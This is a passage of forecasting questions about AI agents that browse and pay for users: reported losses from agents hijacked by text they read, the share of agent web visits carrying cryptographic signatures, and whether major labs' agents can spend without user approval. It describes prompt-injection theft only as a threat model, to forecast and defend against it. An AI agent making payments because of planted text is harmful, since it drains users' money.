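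3. Will a government agency, card network or banking association report that hijacked agents cost their users at least $50 million in 2027, and at least $500 million in 2029? The total includes payments that an agent made because of text it had read, but not purchases that users made themselves at fake shops. Reports published by the following June 30 count. The first threshold is close to the loss in the earlier example of a million users whose agents resist 99.9% of weekly attacks. If nobody publishes a total, the answer is no, but that would be weak evidence that losses were low.

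4. Will more than half of the visits by agents acting for individual users carry a valid cryptographic signature in December 2027, and more than 80% in December 2029? The figure must come from a content network that serves at least 10% of websites, and it must exclude crawlers that collect pages for a company. A network can't count agents that successfully pose as people, so the published share will probably be too high. A no would therefore be stronger evidence against a settlement than a yes would be for one.

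5. On December 31, 2027, will at least two of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer a consumer agent that can spend $100 at a shop the user hasn't named, without the user approving that purchase? Will the same be true of $1,000 on December 31, 2029? Only default settings count, and a general instruction such as "buy what I need for the trip" doesn't count as approval. Anyone with an account can check this by running the agent, which makes it easier to score than the number of confirmations per task. It also tracks the condition on which the profitability of mass theft most depends, the share of agents that can pay without asking.
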